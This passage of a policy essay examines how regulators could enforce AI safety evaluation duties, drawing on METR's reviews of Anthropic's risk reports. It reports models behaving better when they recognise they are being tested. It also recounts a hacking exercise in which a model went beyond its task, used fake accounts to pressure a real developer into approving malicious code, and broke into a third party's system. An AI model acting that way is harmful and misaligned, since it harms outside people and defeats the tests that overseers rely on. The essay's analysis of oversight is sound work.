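Testing each question only once can also make a safeguard look more dependable than it is. For example, a company might ask its model 500 hacking questions once each and report that the model refused 97% of them.

If the model has an independent 97% chance of refusing each time, the probability that it refuses the same question five times in a row is:

0.97^5 ≈ 0.86

The reported 97% would be accurate but misleading because, as with the filter in the hospital example, real attackers ask again.

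This weakness is easier for a regulator to prove than most, because the records show the number of attempts and the calculation is simple. The company's best defence would be to argue that it measured persistence another way.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can sometimes tell that it is being evaluated and may then behave better than in ordinary use. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized". So evaluators who read the model's written reasoning will miss some of these cases.

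Good figures on how often this happens are scarce. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in one automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase more to refusals and how the model phrased them than to a large change in its reasoning about tests. A regulator can't work out from this relative increase in comments what share of good behaviour in a test would disappear outside it.

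An incident at UK AISI shows why the share matters. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour in its own tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and had noted that the model sometimes took reckless actions. UK AISI then gave the model a hacking exercise with its safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests.

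Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 35%. That rate comes from one demanding exercise and can't be generalised to ordinary use. But the result shows that a model can do reasonably well in a developer's behavioural tests and still act badly in a setting those tests didn't cover.

The two organisations found that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the choice as between improved training and awareness of being evaluated. If the developer and an experienced government tester can disagree about why the same models behaved well, the Commission would struggle to prove either explanation in court. It could more easily prove that a company never checked whether its model could recognise an evaluation, because the Code names this ability as a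 possible source of risk.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is the most detailed public example of an outsider checking a developer's safety case. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) on eight claims. Three of these are that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, where a model recognises it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

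Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

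METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But it based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", because it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

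Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report alone therefore gave too favourable a picture, which is a good reason for the AI Office to insist on complete documents.

This review is useful to a regulator because it concerns a conclusion that is probably correct but that the evidence doesn't establish. A company can be right that its model is safe and still have assessed the risk badly. Under Article 55, the bad assessment could be a breach even if nothing ever went wrong. METR didn't apply that legal test, though. It reviewed a company-wide risk report instead of the documents Anthropic sends the AI Office, and it asked whether that report could confidently rule out misalignment, which is probably more than the Act requires.

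METR had found similar problems in earlier reviews. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's tests. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, which is evidence that isn't available before release. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into a third party's system during a test in January, so the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it had appeared.

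METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report's February edition didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from models automating research. By September, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents.

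### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

A breach can be hard to prove even with a numerical threshold, because the measurement may fall too close to it. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

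In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A court would be unlikely to find negligence in the difference between 1.97 and 2, but might be more interested in why the public version sounded more certain than the private one.

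Outsiders can't settle for themselves whether test results prove a breach. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full wouldn't have settled the question, and the AI Office would have the same difficulty even with the complete file.

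### Enforcing the process

The Commission can still enforce duties of process. It can check whether a company ran the tests it reported, kept the records, repeated the runs, gave outsiders enough time and followed its own Framework. Courts are used to deciding whether a professional, such as a surgeon, took reasonable care in a field where the experts disagree.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She thinks evaluators could end up certifying that a company followed its procedure when nobody knows whether the procedure works.

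That is a real danger, and a company with a large compliance team could produce excellent paperwork about weak tests. But process duties can also uncover facts that nobody knew. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material METR had requested, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's request led to this discovery without relying on a settled theory of misalignment.

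Process duties also suit the Commission's first cases because a company can't easily blame the state of the science for breaching them. If it has no record of why it stopped testing, or never tested its filter against a persistent attacker, it is responsible for that omission. Cases about whether a well-documented test was good enough can wait until there are more results to compare it with.

### Standards and the supply of evaluators

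Technical standards would give the Commission a firmer basis for those later cases. A standard could require testers to report every attempt, describe their elicitation and repeat important runs, and the Commission could then easily prove that a step was missing. A harmonised European standard would help most because a company that follows one is presumed to comply. No such standard appears to cover the evaluation of systemic risk yet.

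Work is at an early stage on other standards, including Singapore's proposal and those the UK has promised to detail before the G20 meets. The Code already allows signatories to rely on international standards as far as these cover its provisions. But if a standard is set too early, a company that meets it could use it to defend a test that everyone has since come to recognise as weak.

There is also no reliable count of qualified, independent evaluators, and the AI Office is still working out how to score their qualifications. Much of the detailed public work on Anthropic comes from METR, which published at least six tests or reviews of the company's models and risk reports in 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same internal access as its risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of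 their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, though it may redact confidential information.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compared this with auditing, where the rules would probably require an accountant to withdraw in similar circumstances. METR's willingness to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate counts in its favour, but the objection about authority remains, because a company that disliked such a review could decline to commission the next one.

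Experts appointed by the Commission wouldn't need the company's permission. The Commission may set up a standing list and choose from it without a new selection procedure, which would save time in an urgent case. It must consider shared personnel, shared resources and recent contracts with AI companies. The rules don't mention friendships, though working from the same building might count as sharing resources. While the field is this small, the people who know a developer's models best will often have worked with that developer recently, and its lawyers will point this out if the experts' findings lead to a fine.
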